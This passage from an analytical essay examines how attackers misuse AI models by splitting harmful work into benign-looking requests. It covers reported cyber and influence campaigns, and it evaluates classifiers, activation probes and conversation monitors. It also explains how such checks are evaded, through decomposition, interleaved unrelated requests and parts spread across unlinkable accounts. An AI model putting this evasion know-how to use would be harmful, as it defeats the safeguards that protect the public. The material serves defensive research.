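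Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does have an interest in how people see AI risk, and Meta had an interest too, because it had released open models. But a motive to exaggerate is not evidence that Anthropic invented the campaign.

The attribution to China is also hard to assess. Graham said it rested on the attackers' hidden infrastructure, targets that matched known Chinese interests, and a work schedule with breaks for lunch and Chinese national holidays. Such a schedule is easy to fake. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American model when it was likely to be caught, and wondered whether the group wanted to be seen. But the attackers' identity has little bearing on whether recombination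 worked.

A more relevant objection came from Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. She gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign, but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. Without the prompts, nobody outside the company and its partners can judge whether the tasks looked innocent. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since other attackers could copy them, but it could show them to an independent reviewer. The claim that the tasks looked innocent also suits Anthropic, because missing an innocent-looking task is more excusable than believing a lie, though the company's own report puts more emphasis on the lie.

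Later endorsements have added little evidence. MITRE, an American non-profit, now has an entry for the campaign in ATT&CK, its standard catalogue of attack techniques, but the entry relies on Anthropic's account. The evidence for some newer cases is better. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes indicators of compromise for several, and Microsoft had already described the methods used in one.

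### Speed, scale and depth

The cyber chapter of that report covers attacks Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found that the 2025 group's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, helped by free frameworks that do much of the same work.

The chapter uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have without it. It considers uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. One attacker went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A lone French-speaking hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic doesn't define depth precisely, but it seems to include how far attackers get into systems they don't understand. Members of one extortion group often left the details of an unfamiliar network to the AI.

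By these measures, the 2025 campaign gained mainly in speed and scale. Graham estimated that Claude, directed by one human operator, did the work of a ten-person team. There is less evidence that the campaign gained in depth, since the attackers used known techniques and most of their attempts failed.

Uplift, however, is the difference between what attackers can do with AI and without it, and Anthropic could observe only what they did with it. Unlike Yu and colleagues in their experiment, Anthropic had no comparison group working without AI. It also warns that autonomy and harm are separate, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. We can therefore infer very little from the 80 to 90% figure about how much damage the 2025 campaign did.

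The chapter contains no clear case in which harmless-looking tasks were enough by themselves. One group of Chinese-speaking operators had a lead AI agent divide work among many others running at the same time, but Anthropic does not suggest that they did this to hide the work's purpose. Dividing a large job is an ordinary way to run AI agents, and a monitor that treated it as suspicious would flag much legitimate work.

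The weapons chapter describes a closer case. A Russian buyer of military and civilian goods asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which Anthropic calls "individually mundane". But the buyer also had Claude write briefings that openly described getting round European trade controls, and a reviewer who saw one would have had good reason to stop it.

### Targets first, then a framework

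If the attackers had been bricoleurs, they would have started from what they had rather than from a plan. According to Anthropic's summary, the operators chose their targets and then developed a framework to attack them. Klein instead describes an operator entering a target into a framework that already existed. Both accounts could be true if the group reused the framework for later targets. In either case, the group had decided to break into organisations before Claude performed any of the tasks, and it built a system to do so. Engineers work in this order, so the case counts against the prediction.

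The group's tools look more like a bricoleur's stock. Most were free programs that security testers already used, and the group focused its own development mainly on connecting them. In an earlier report on how attackers misuse its models, Anthropic also found familiar parts in a new arrangement. All 13,873 of its observations of malicious activity fitted existing ATT&CK categories, but ATT&CK had no category for AI running a whole attack, which was typical of the most dangerous users. But engineers also use standard parts, as Lévi-Strauss conceded, and this group selected its tools for the project and had Claude perform each task to order.

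Some of the extortionists in the September 2026 report worked more like bricoleurs. One of them searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys that developers had left exposed, and collected stolen access tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Most of this person's confirmed break-ins began with something from these two collections. The choice of victim seems to have depended largely on which keys worked. When members of the group found a victim's keys to an AI service, they used them to run further attacks. The materials at hand shaped the criminals' aims, as Lévi-Strauss's account predicts, but those materials were stolen keys, not benign outputs. Like the spammer with his old email addresses, these criminals improvised with what they found and had the AI produce whatever else they needed.

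## Accurate news and harmless text used to mislead

A person can mislead readers with accurate articles alone, by choosing which ones to put together. A misleading story only has to be read to do harm, whereas malicious code has to run. News is also closer than software to Lévi-Strauss's original subject, because news stories, like the elements of a myth, already mean something before anyone rearranges them.

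In November 2022, The Washington Post published an article headlined "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". This was true, and it can happen even with a good vaccine if most people are vaccinated. Suppose 900,000 people in a city of a million are vaccinated, the disease kills one in 1,000 unvaccinated people, and the vaccine cuts this risk by 80%. Then 180 vaccinated people and 100 unvaccinated people die, so 64% of the dead were vaccinated. Someone who saw only the headline, next to an article calling vaccines dangerous, could easily conclude that the vaccine was useless.

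### Accurate articles shared by people who share false ones

Goel, Green and colleagues (2025) use that headline as an example in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, although it appeared a year after their data end. Their study, published in Nature Human Behaviour, tested whether people who share unreliable news also favour mainstream articles that support the same stories.

They took 1.6 million American Twitter users whom other researchers had matched to voter records, and collected the news links these users posted between May 2018 and November 2021. After dropping articles that fewer than 20 people had shared, they had about 420,000 left. About 24,000 of these came from outlets that regularly publish false content, according to NewsGuard, a service that rates news sites.

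Goel and colleagues then scored each pair of one unreliable and one reliable article by how many people had shared both, compared with the number they would expect from each article's popularity. Ten people sharing both articles would raise the score more if each article had 25 sharers than if each had 250. About 91,000 mainstream articles had a score in the top 1%. The study compared them with about 51,000 articles that never reached the top 5% and came from the same outlets.

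Finally, Goel and colleagues used software to extract short statements of who did what to whom, such as "vaccine cause shingles", from the unreliable articles and from claims that fact-checkers had judged false. They call these statements "potentially misleading narratives" because such a phrase is neither true nor false by itself. The mainstream articles in the top group contained an average of 0.94 of these narratives, compared with 0.58 in the comparison group.

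The difference is real but modest. Goel and colleagues matched articles against more than 27,000 phrases, so any article was likely to contain some by chance, and they treat the 0.58 as noise. After they adjusted for the politics of each article's audience, articles in the top group had 1.24 times the odds of containing such a narrative. If 40% of ordinary articles contained one, about 45% of articles in the top group would.

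The score also doesn't show that anyone used the two articles together. It counts people who shared both at some point in three and a half years, possibly for unrelated reasons, and the main analysis left out what they wrote when sharing them. Goel and colleagues checked whether these people were sharing mainstream articles to attack them. In a sample of 100 tweets by people who had shared at least five unreliable articles, a majority of annotators saw criticism in only three. This makes it less likely that people shared the mainstream articles to criticize them, but it doesn't establish that they intended to mislead.

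The case studies are better evidence of how people used particular articles. People used a 2017 report by the American broadcaster NPR about polio vaccine strains to argue against Covid vaccines. They also cited a 2012 New York Times article about faulty postal ballots as evidence about the 2020 election, and one user wrote that "Even The NY Times agreed". Among people who shared unreliable stories about voter fraud, the most popular of 99 Washington Post articles on the subject was about a plot against Abraham Lincoln in 1864.

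But the method also picks up articles that would be little use for misleading anyone. Goel and colleagues examined nine articles containing a narrative about vaccinated people spreading disease. Three had headlines that could mislead, and two were old reports in a new context. The other four had no obvious use for misleading people.

On average, about 121 people in the data shared each mainstream article in the top group, compared with 58 for each unreliable article. The 121 includes everyone who shared the article for ordinary reasons, so it measures the potential reach of a misleading use rather than its actual reach.

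*Junk News & Information Sharing During the 2019 UK General Election* (2020) found a related practice among 22 of the most popular stories from unreliable sites. Nearly all of them slanted reporting by established outlets, often by distorting or exaggerating it. A fact-checker could catch a distorted sentence much more easily than a misleading use of an unaltered article.

### Three true sentences

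Consider this report about an imaginary bakery:

> The bakery started using a new flour. Eleven customers complained. The bakery went back to its old flour.

Readers will think the customers disliked the new flour. In fact, they complained about a sticking door, and the bakery changed back because its usual mill had reopened after repairs. A fact-checker who checked each sentence with the bakery would mark all three true. If the sentence about the complaints came first, readers would probably attribute them to something else, even though the wording was the same.

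Checking each item misses the false claim because the report only implies it. The checker has to write down that implied claim, here "customers disliked the new flour", and check it instead. This takes judgement because people can disagree about what a report implies, and a writer can always reply that they never said it.

In the payroll example, the snooper did the subtraction. Here the writer chooses the order of the sentences, but the reader infers the unstated connection between them. The false conclusion may therefore never appear in writing, even in the finished text.

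Researchers often measure misinformation by rating whole outlets, which misses even more because a reliable outlet's article counts as reliable wherever somebody posts it. Goel and colleagues suggest that journalists consider what a headline could be used to support, as well as whether it is true. The Washington Post later changed its headline to one indicating that the article offered an explanation. In 2020 Facebook began warning people who were about to share an article more than 90 days old. Both measures make an article more "pre-constrained", in Lévi-Strauss's terms, so it is harder to put to a new use. They also leave the article available to everyone else, whereas mistakenly blocking it would not.

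### Pictures and captions

Researchers have built a test for this kind of harm using memes, which are pictures with short captions. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) gives the example of the caption "love the way you smell today", which becomes an insult when paired with a picture of a skunk.

Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset, released in 2020, contains more than 10,000 memes. Its designers took hateful memes and looked for the smallest change that would make each one harmless, either a new picture or a new caption. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) calls the altered versions "benign confounders". If a hateful meme has one of each kind, its picture and its caption each also appear in a harmless meme. In the earlier formula for the odds of harm, the ratio for each part is then 1, so a reviewer who sees only one part learns nothing about whether the meme is hateful.

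According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), 40% of the memes in the original test set were hateful only when image and text were combined, and another 40% were benign confounders. Half of all the memes were hateful, so random guessing would be right about half the time. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020) reports that the best methods of the time reached 64.73% accuracy, well below that of people.

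In *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025), systems that used a meme's picture and text together consistently beat those that used only one, across three collections including Facebook's. But recent general-purpose models still make many mistakes. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested four of them on 354 memes, apparently from a different collection. Claude Opus 4.6 classified 79% correctly, GPT-5.5 about 69%, Gemini 3.1 Pro about 68%, and Kimi K2.6 62%. Kimi was only slightly better than chance at ranking harmful memes above harmless ones. These were leading models in April 2026, and newer ones may do better.

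These results matter for any safeguard that checks several outputs together. Even with both a picture and its caption, a monitor still has to interpret the joke, which is harder than subtracting one payroll total from another. The dataset doesn't show how common such harm is, because its designers created the matched pairs deliberately.

### Ordinary writing for false speakers

Influence operations, which are covert campaigns to change opinion, often use AI for otherwise ordinary work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that had ChatGPT translate articles about Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, into Argentinian Spanish. The network also asked for short articles on general Argentinian news. It published some of this text on Facebook Pages that posed as local news outlets but were run by people in Uruguay,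 Armenia and Pakistan.

Translation falls in OpenAI's gray zone, and a reviewer would have little reason to stop a news item about Argentina. But much of the deception lay in the publisher's false identity, which the operators supplied themselves, so the harm did not come only from combining harmless text. By the earlier test, a fake newsroom is more like a stolen password than an arrangement of harmless outputs.

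Text may reveal little about how it will be used, as in a scam that OpenAI reported in October 2025. The scammers invited people to a chat group where an "investment expert" and several investors seemed to be talking. The scammers had written every part and used ChatGPT to translate the whole conversation from Chinese at once. A check of the full text might still not have shown that the same people would post it under half a dozen names.

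Some operators used different models for different stages. A Russian operation called Stop News used ChatGPT to write scripts, French translations, and scene descriptions apparently meant for another company's video generator. OpenAI saw the text but could not confirm which service made the videos, so probably only the operators saw every stage. One finished video had a grammatical error in its French caption that was not in ChatGPT's translation. Whoever assembled the video introduced the error, probably by transcribing the audio without a French speaker to check it.

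In another case from the February 2026 report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign went ahead without it. About two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, and it did. The user's reports also mentioned that the operation ran Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own computers.

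Many of the requests in these operations were not benign. Anthropic describes someone in Bangladesh who used Claude to produce at least 300 false stories with a program called "fake_news_3.py". A Kenyan user ordered political tweets in batches of 50 and told Claude to make them look like spontaneous public comment. Someone working with Russian state media told Claude to remove warnings that claims were unverified. Anyone reading these requests would have had reason to stop them without seeing what the user did with the results.

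The case closest to Goel and colleagues' study is a network that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The network ran about 70 invented news sites and used Claude to rewrite articles by legitimate journalists. It gave the same story opposite slants for different audiences, added politics to stories that had none, and moved stories to other regions without their original context. This last practice resembles sharing an old article as if it were new. The network also used Claude to write original articles, so accurate material was only part of the operation.

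### How many people they reached

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity confined to one community on one platform, to 6. Most of the operations scored near the bottom.

| Operation | Reported reach | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political tweets | No sign of reaching real people | 1 |
| French agency's network | At least 8,913 articles, most with little visible engagement | 2 |
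| Stop News | 172 followers on its main X account; about 5,100 views per YouTube video | 2 |
| Russian network Rybar | From 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets from one batch | 3 |
| Rudnev campaign | Typically under ten reactions per Facebook post, but some articles on Argentinian news sites | 4 |

The Rybar figures come closest to a controlled comparison. The operator asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in one request, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed came from an account with 827. Differences in wording may have had some effect, but audience size is a much more likely explanation for the gap in views.

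Anthropic similarly found that content reached the largest real audiences when state media distributed it, and that distribution mattered more than the AI text. One Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic prepared daily material for a radio station, and Anthropic put the operation in Category 4.

These campaigns may have done harm despite their low numbers. Anthropic stopped several before they had built an audience, and OpenAI knew that it had probably found only part of the campaign against Takaichi. View counts also don't measure whether people changed their opinions. Still, the low figures are a reason to doubt that text that is easy to produce is enough to make an influence operation effective.

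### What a model cannot make to order

The best support so far for the prediction about starting points comes from people who share existing articles, because they work from a stock they did not make. The New York Times article on postal ballots was eight years old when people used it against the 2020 election, and nobody had commissioned it for that purpose.

The evidence only partly supports the prediction, because even if the articles are older than the sharer's aim, the sharer may not have started from them. Someone who already believed in widespread fraud could have searched for articles to support that belief. That would still fit Lévi-Strauss's bricoleur, who has a project in mind before looking over the available materials, but not a stricter reading of the prediction. Researchers could use dated tweets to check whether people usually made the false claim before or after they first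 shared the article.

The voter-fraud articles also suggest how a stock limits the result. Goel and colleagues found six reports of particular cases or allegations, which people could offer as proof of fraud on a huge scale. Four of the six concerned Republicans or Trump supporters, so they fit poorly with the claim that fraud had cost Trump the election. People who shared them seem to have made do with what was available, as a bricoleur does. But the researchers had selected articles from liberal outlets, which may explain the pattern. There is also no evidence that the sharers changed their aim to suit the articles, so the case gives only weak support to the prediction that the stock shapes the aim.

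Operators who order text from a model look much more like engineers than bricoleurs, because their aim shapes the material instead of the material shaping their aim. The French agency specified the format and length of its articles, and the Kenyan user the number of tweets. Even when the agency started from real journalism, Claude could rewrite it to suit each audience.

A rewritten article, though, no longer carries the original outlet's name. A model can imitate the style of The New York Times in seconds, but the newspaper will not have published the result. That matters because, as Goel told Maryland Today in *Misinformation spreaders reframe news from reputable sources to support false claims*, people promoting misleading stories use the credibility of mainstream sources to strengthen their own.

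Some operators combine AI text with material they find or buy. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that posted AI-written comments about electricity prices beside links to legitimate news stories. OpenAI has a stake in that debate because its business depends on data centres, but it acknowledges that the public concerns were real and that the posts got little or no engagement. The operators deceived people mainly by posing as Americans.

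A Russian operation in OpenAI's February report also needed an audience in Kenya. The operators could generate as many articles as they wanted with ChatGPT, but they still needed somewhere to publish them. One of the Facebook Pages they used, "Kenya Watchtower", had previously been called "Farmtown5", and OpenAI thinks they acquired it from an unrelated supplier.

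## Checks that read a whole exchange or conversation

An AI company can decide how much of its own traffic each check reads. If the harm in a set of outputs comes from how someone arranges them, a check that reads the whole set should catch misuse that checks on single outputs miss. Researchers have tested this by comparing narrower and wider checks on similar material. The wider checks usually do better, although many of the parts in these tests were not harmless to begin with.

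### Reading the answer with the request

Anthropic stopped checking requests and answers separately because attackers could split a harmful request into scattered pieces for the model to rejoin, or have the model disguise its answer. Both tricks make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but two such attacks cut its score to 49% and 32.3%. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the difference between the two is worrying because attackers can probably find versions that weaken the model even less.

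The replacement, an "exchange classifier", first judges the request alone. It then checks the answer in small batches of words as the model writes it, together with the conversation so far. Anthropic expected this to help against scattered requests because the rejoined pieces often become recognisable once the model starts to answer.

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each version of the system, using eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Testers found 13 such methods in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, but that could easily be luck, since the old rate would have produced only about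 four vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts.

### The cheap screen and the probe

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the pair it replaced. Anthropic's two-stage screening reduced the computation, since only suspicious exchanges reach the larger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that uses the model's internal activity.

A language model turns the text it is processing into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to choose the next word. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

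score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here each a is an activation, each w is its weight and b is a constant. A high score means the activations resemble those from harmful exchanges in the training data. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that, for one mid-sized open model, the probe needs about 377,000 operations for each word or piece of a word, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

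One odd word can produce a high score, so Anthropic trained the probe on averages over 16 words or pieces of words. Another problem is that two exchanges can begin with the same harmless text when only one goes on to something harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm for the shared beginning. Anthropic's method gives that beginning very little weight in training, so the probe can score it as harmless until the harmful text arrives. This helps avoid false blocks, but it also means Anthropic did not design the probe to guess what a harmless part might be for.

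The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines both scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic compared four versions:

| Version | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
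|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on everything | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final version uses about a fortieth of the computing power needed to run the exchange classifier on everything. Its refusal rate was 0.05%, compared with the 0.38% that Anthropic published for its 2025 system. Most of that fall did not come from reading requests and answers together, because the 2025 design refused only 0.073% when Anthropic rebuilt it for this comparison. Adding the probe saved computing power and slightly raised refusals. The 0.05% was measured in December 2025, while the system ran in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it includes any requests that deserved refusal.

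Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no method that drew answers to all eight questions with even half the normal detail. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is harder to break than the two-classifier version, because at that version's rate testers would have found only about two vulnerabilities in the same number of attempts. Paid testers of the two-classifier version also found no method that worked on all eight questions, though expert testers outside the programme later found one using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

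As in the 2025 tests, the goal in these was to get a forbidden answer out of the model, so they did not measure recombination. If the payroll snooper asks for the second total in a new conversation, the exchange classifier's input doesn't include the first. Even in a single conversation, its input would include both totals but no forbidden answer. The classifiers' rules also cover only the four kinds of weapon in the test questions, so they don't cover code for a fraud or a break-in.

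### Following a series of requests

A sequential monitor reassesses a conversation each time someone adds to it. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. Pramod and colleagues describe the monitor as a language model that receives the user's requests and any tool results, but not the AI's replies, and estimates the probability that the user has a harmful goal. In one variant, it lists up to five possible goals with a probability of harm for each, and the highest probability becomes the score.

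Chen and colleagues also built DecomposedHarm, a dataset of harmful tasks for AI agents divided into series of requests that look benign. People checked the divided tasks. The part for agents contains 582 harmful series and 583 harmless ones. Each harmful series has three to thirteen requests, typically seven, and a label marks the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable.

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every message has much more to process than one that reads each message once. In a conversation of 72 messages of 100 words each, it reads 262,800 words instead of 7,200. It is therefore important that monitors use little compute, and Chen and colleagues found that small models did the job well. Pramod and colleagues found the same for divided tasks, even with a model of 2 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

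Pramod and colleagues, at Oxford, turned DecomposedHarm into full conversations for their October 2026 benchmark. Gemma 4, an open model, played the agent and made up its tool results. They added versions with unrelated requests in between, versions in which the agent refuses partway, and 2,828 conversations about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. They tested 17 monitor configurations on the resulting set of about 6,200 transcripts.

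They measured detection mainly by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful conversation higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two harmful conversations score 9 and 6, and two harmless ones score 7 and 2. The harmful conversation scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A monitor that guesses gets about 0.5, and one that ranks every harmful conversation above every harmless one gets 1.

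With Gemma 4 as the monitor, reading only the agent's current message gave an AUC of 0.90 for divided tasks, and reading the whole conversation gave 0.96. The improvement looks larger when measured by attacks caught. When Pramod and colleagues let each monitor flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, the one that read only the current message caught 78% of the harmful conversations, and the one that read the whole conversation caught 96%.

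A monitor with a high AUC may still be unusable for a provider. Some versions ranked conversations well but gave the top score to so many harmless ones that no setting kept false flags below 10%. When false flags were limited to 2%, still 40 times Anthropic's refusal rate, most of the main Gemma monitors had no workable setting for at least one of the two kinds of attack.

The wide monitor was also no better than guessing at detecting prompt injection, with an AUC of 0.52. In that part of the benchmark, the harmless conversations contain the attacker's instruction too, but the agent ignores it, so a monitor that judged the conversation's content found the same suspicious text in harmful and harmless conversations. When Pramod and colleagues had it judge the agent's latest action instead, with the conversation as background, its AUC rose to 0.985 and it remained almost as good at detecting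 divided tasks. The result favours monitoring what an agent does, but that isn't possible when the model only writes text and the user acts on it elsewhere.

### Flagging at the right time

Pramod and colleagues also asked when a monitor raises its first flag. They define a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to doing anything harmful and closes when it carries out the user's overall goal. In one transcript, with messages numbered 0 to 71, the window runs from message 25 to 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag is inside the window.

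A flag raised after the window is too late to undo some harms, such as data theft. A flag raised before it may stop someone whose requests have so far been ordinary, and the provider would have little evidence to justify the block to that user or to its own staff.

The monitors did badly by this measure. The monitor with an AUC of 0.96 placed its first flag inside the window in only 17% of harmful conversations, and the best Gemma monitor did so in 50%. A monitor can have a high AUC and still flag at the wrong time because AUC depends on the highest score anywhere in a conversation, not on when it occurs. Almost all the badly timed flags were early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

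Giving an early flag no credit is severe, since the flag would still have prevented the harm. The edges of the window are also uncertain. AI models chose where it opens, and when two of them labelled the same 40 conversations, they picked the same message in 67.5%. Opening the window four messages earlier raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. However, Pramod and colleagues chose each monitor's threshold on the same conversations they used to score it. Choosing the threshold on separate data lowered the Gemma monitors' timing scores by about 12 points on average.

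The early flags are still a problem for automatic blocking. They suggest that the monitors react to how a series of requests sounds, before the agent has done anything wrong. The test with refusals suggests the same. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, most of the monitoring models that judged its actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations.

Timing is harder still when the model supplies only text. A monitor can detect an agent sending a fraudulent email, but a user who has collected the last harmless part does the rest in private, and the last request may look like all the others. The payroll case is unusually easy because the snooper needs both totals, so a monitor can allow the first and stop the second. Stopping the second wouldn't help if the snooper could get that total from a colleague.

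### Unrelated requests and long histories

An attacker can make a series of related requests harder to recognise by putting unrelated ones between them. The related requests then make up a smaller share of what the monitor reads. If the monitor keeps only the latest requests, the unrelated ones also push earlier related requests out of its memory.

Chen and colleagues found that adding random harmless requests made recognition worse. The effect was small in the Oxford benchmark, where catch rates for the Gemma monitors fell by 1 to 5 percentage points and AUC barely changed. But Pramod and colleagues added at most one unrelated request between consecutive parts, with only a 50% chance each time, so a seven-part series gained three on average. Ordinary users often send far more requests than that in a day, and a patient attacker could add as many.

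Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, studied this wider case, in which a provider monitors one user across up to 400 requests. They used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models could not answer, along with some cybersecurity questions. A weak model divided each question, sent the parts to a stronger model and combined the answers. GPT-5, now long out of date, answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, 18.7% under the best jailbreak and 51% when the questions were divided. Dividing the questions helped most with models that refused often, and worked no better than jailbreaking on several others.

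The models did not treat many of the parts as benign. In the original version of the attack, GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of them. The attack succeeded using those answers, so refusing about half the parts was not enough to stop it.

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a detector reading a single part alone could distinguish parts of the refused questions from parts of questions that leading models answer freely. This is fairly close to the blind test of the prediction that inspecting a part does not reveal its use, although the detector was an AI model and judged requests instead of answers. A ready-made safety classifier, Llama Guard, scored an AUC of 0.60. After training on examples of the same attack, it scored 0.76, compared with 0.89 for jailbreak prompts. Inspecting a part therefore gave some information about its origin, but not enough to justify blocking it.

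To monitor a user across requests, Brown and colleagues scored each request separately and kept the 30 most suspicious, however old they were. A language model then assessed the user from those 30 together. An attacker therefore can't push earlier parts out of memory just by asking for other things. The AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small classifier, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a larger model. The difference makes sense, because a monitor with all the parts must still work out how they fit together, which is the structure S in the equation from Glukhov and colleagues (2023).

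The method selects requests by how suspicious each one looks alone, so the 30 may leave out an ordinary request whose answer can be recombined into something harmful. For example, neither payroll total would stand out in a manager's history of wage queries. Large numbers of harmless requests also still raised the false alarm rate considerably.

*Magnet* (2026) argues that monitors should record what a user has progressively become able to do, instead of trying to infer what the user intends. That would suit bricolage better than looking for a plan, but the provider would need to know which combinations are dangerous. *Magnet* also warns that if a user's history is compressed too simply, noisy content can hide the important parts.

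### What providers can rely on now

Probes may make it affordable to monitor long sessions. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) applied them to AI coding work. Outside testers had found at least one successful attack for 77 of 88 harmful behaviours. With the probe running, 16 of the 88 still had at least one successful attack that it missed. This is a large reduction in risk, though an attacker needs only one method that works. The probe also rarely flagged any of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest of which ran to about a million words or pieces of words.

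Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

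The quoted passage does not identify the weakness, so the pause is not evidence that recombination in particular is getting past the classifiers. One likely reason for a rising standard is that a stronger model can still be dangerous even after a clumsy jailbreak takes away more of its ability. Anthropic gives something up by pausing, so the decision is more persuasive than a statement of concern would be. It also suggests that a good test result, such as the one from January, holds only for the models and kinds of misuse tested.

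### How much of the harm is in the arrangement?

If harm can lie entirely in how harmless parts are combined, a monitor that reads all the parts together should outperform one that reads each part separately. It did in tests by Pramod and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues. But some of the improvement came from the rest of the conversation helping the monitor judge a single doubtful action, such as an email that might be a routine notice or part of a fraud.

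The Oxford benchmark contains few conversations that are harmful only because of how their parts are combined. The AI model that labelled the 1,164 harmful conversations found a concretely harmful action in all but 105, and Pramod and colleagues left those 105 out of the catch rates. Those 105 are probably the most like the payroll example, so the rise from 78% to 96% is weak evidence about such cases. A better test of the prediction would compare the two kinds of monitor using only parts that independent reviewers had approved one by one.

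The distinction matters less to providers than the fact that checks that read more of a conversation catch much of what narrower checks miss. That advantage depends on the parts arriving in one place. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) used the same monitor on difficult security exercises that an AI system had divided into parts. It caught essentially every attack when the parts were in one conversation, but about a fifth when the attacker spread them over separate accounts. The attacker also presented each part as ordinary engineering work, which may explain some of the difference. But a monitor that reads one conversation at a time would have had no way to connect the parts, however well it read each one.

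## What a provider cannot see when requests come from separate accounts

If an attacker spreads the parts of a task over several accounts, the provider could try comparing requests across all its users. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (August 2026), Bowen Sun and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University proved a limit on how well this can work, however good the monitor is. Their proof concerns an attacker whose accounts the provider cannot connect and who combines the answers elsewhere.

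### Who asks and who ends up with the answers

Sun and colleagues group requests in two ways. A "linkable group" is a set of requests that the provider can connect, for instance because they came from the same account. An "access coalition" is a set of requests whose answers all reach the same person or group. The two often differ, because one person can have several accounts and several people can share one.

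An access coalition is close to Lévi-Strauss's idea of a stock, since it depends on which parts somebody has, not why they asked for them. It doesn't require intent to deceive. For example, the payroll clerk might have one total from their own account and the other from a colleague's email.

The proof compares two worlds. Suppose one account asks the payroll database for the total salary of eleven people, including Ann, and another asks for the total without her. In the first world, the accounts belong to two managers writing separate reports who never share the figures. In the second, both belong to the snooper. The requests, accounts and timing are identical in both worlds, so a monitor that has only this information must act the same way in both. If it allows both requests, the snooper can subtract one total from the other to get Ann's salary, but blocking either request would also prevent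 a manager from getting a figure for a report.

A better monitor would not help, because nothing in the requests shows who will combine the answers. This is true even for the defender Sun and colleagues assume, who has the full history of every account, unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of what each answer would supply. Reading the answers or the model's internal activity doesn't help either, since both come from the same requests. The conversation monitors described earlier can therefore help a provider understand the parts better, but not identify who has them.

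### The price of stopping every task

The provider can still stop the attacker by blocking everyone who asks for the same thing. A task fails if the attacker lacks one necessary part, so the provider needs to block only one part of each task. It does best to choose the part with the fewest legitimate requests. D is the sum of these smallest numbers over all the tasks, which is how many legitimate requests the provider must block to stop every task. If B is the number of legitimate requests it expects to block, and the attacker asks for each part once, the lowest success rate the provider can hold the attacker to is

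attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

Suppose D is 10 and the provider is willing to block 4 legitimate requests on average. Its best policy is to block every request for the chosen parts, including the ten legitimate ones, with a probability of 40%, and otherwise to block nothing. The attack then succeeds 60% of the time. To prevent it entirely, the provider has to block all ten legitimate requests every time.

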